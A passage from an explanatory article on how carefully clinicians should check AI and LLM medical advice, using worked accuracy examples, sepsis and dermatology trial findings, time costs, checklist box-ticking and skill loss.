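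Suppose the clinician adopts 64% of the correct advice and resists 65% of the wrong advice, roughly the rates in the dermatology experiment. Suppose stricter checking then raises resistance to wrong advice to 100%, but lowers adoption of correct advice to 50% because the clinician has become more suspicious of all advice.

| | Cases | Right with ordinary checking | Right with stricter checking |
|---|---|---|---|
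| Both right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 3.25 | 5 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84.25 | 82.5 |

The clinician now catches every error they can, yet the result is worse than before and well below the AI's 90%. Cases where only the AI is right are five times as common as cases where only the clinician is right, so losing one percentage point of adoption cancels a gain of five points in resistance. Even with perfect resistance, the clinician would have to adopt 80% of the correct advice to match the AI.

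This is a serious objection to checking everything strictly. In this example, a hospital that introduced a checklist and counted only the errors it caught would report a success, even though decisions about its patients had got worse.

### When strict checking is still worth it

This result depends on the AI being more accurate than the clinician, which varies with the task. If the numbers are reversed, so that only the clinician is right in 25 cases and only the AI is right in 5, the same stricter checking raises accuracy from about 84% to 92.5%, higher than either could reach alone. The sepsis cases in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment were closer to this situation. Even a very accurate AI becomes less likely to be right than the clinician when it lacks a fact that the clinician has, such as the weight of the woman who needed apixaban.

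Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In the example, stricter checking leaves 12.5 cases in which the clinician wrongly rejects good advice, while accepting everything leaves 5 in which the clinician gives up a right answer for a wrong one. If following wrong advice does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice (12.5 ÷ 5), strict checking is safer despite its lower accuracy. That could easily be true when the AI proposes a dangerous drug and the clinician would otherwise wait a day for a test result. It would be false if the AI correctly recommended urgent antibiotics for sepsis and the clinician would otherwise wait.

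Some AI errors also affect many more patients than one doctor's mistake would, because an LLM that has learned the wrong dose may recommend it in every hospital that uses the system. If one clinician catches and reports the error, the developer can correct it for everyone, a benefit that a case-by-case calculation leaves out. But clinicians may not be the best people to find such errors. The physicians in the oversight experiment did poorly enough that the paper reporting it calls for hospitals and developers, who can look for patterns across many cases, to share the responsibility.

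Clinicians can also avoid much of the loss by checking strictly only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are complex, including 4 of the 5 in which only the clinician is right but just 5 of the 25 in which only the AI is right. If the clinician checks those 20 strictly and follows the AI in the rest, the decisions are right in 65 + 20 + 2.5 + 4 = 91.5 cases, slightly more than with the AI alone.

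This works only if clinicians can tell which cases are risky. Sivaraman and colleagues analyzed 6,928 past sepsis patients and found that, overall, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions. That advantage disappeared in patients whose viable treatments differed widely, and in those with abnormal results in several organ systems. Illness severity made no clear difference. A clinician using a similar system might therefore check most carefully when several very different treatments seem reasonable, even if the patient isn't especially sick.

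Clinicians don't seem to concentrate their checking in this way without help. Ashoo cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The 100% resistance rate in the example above is far beyond what these clinicians could have achieved.

### Time, box-ticking and loss of skill

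Ashoo doubts that full verification is practical. To confirm an LLM's conclusion, a physician may have to read the studies, interpret them, weigh any conflicting findings and reach their own conclusion, which is most of the work the LLM was supposed to save.

The trials don't show how much time checking takes, because most of them let physicians decide how carefully to check. Bokov and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians spent about ten minutes on a case with or without the LLM. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

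Clinicians can't give every AI output a full check. A doctor who receives 20 outputs a day and spends five minutes on each will need an hour and 40 minutes. Spending five minutes on two of them, two minutes on five and 20 seconds on the other 13 would take about 24 minutes. A hospital that fills the time saved by AI with extra appointments will leave no time even for these shorter checks.

Compulsory checklists could also fill the record with checks that nobody made. If the record system requires four ticks before a doctor can sign an order, a busy doctor will soon learn to tick all four without looking anything up. The next clinician might then trust the decision more than they should. A short answer, such as the patient's weight today or the sentence in the guideline that supports the dose, would be harder to fake. Nobody has tested whether requiring such answers keeps clinicians honest,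 and requiring them for every output would bring back the problem of time.

Clinicians may also lose the skills that checking depends on. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, a qualitative study, warns that those who rely heavily on AI could lose the habit of independent reasoning and struggle when the AI fails or the case is unusual, though it did not measure such a decline. In the invented example, if skill loss cut the cases in which only the clinician was right from 5 to 2, even perfect resistance could rescue only those 2. The paper on the oversight experiment suggests that making an independent assessment first may help preserve diagnostic skill. That would be a reason to do so at least some of the time, even though it didn't improve oversight.

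### Results from older models

Newer models have overtaken most of the models tested in these trials. The first Qazi trial and the Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and the dermatology experiment used Llama-4 Scout. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

The age of the models matters most for results that depend on how often the AI is right. As AI improves, there will probably be fewer cases where the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, which strengthens the objection to strict checking for routine decisions. The trials with planted errors should stay relevant longer, because they measured how physicians respond to a wrong answer, however rarely one appears. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, since a doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one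 to be wrong.
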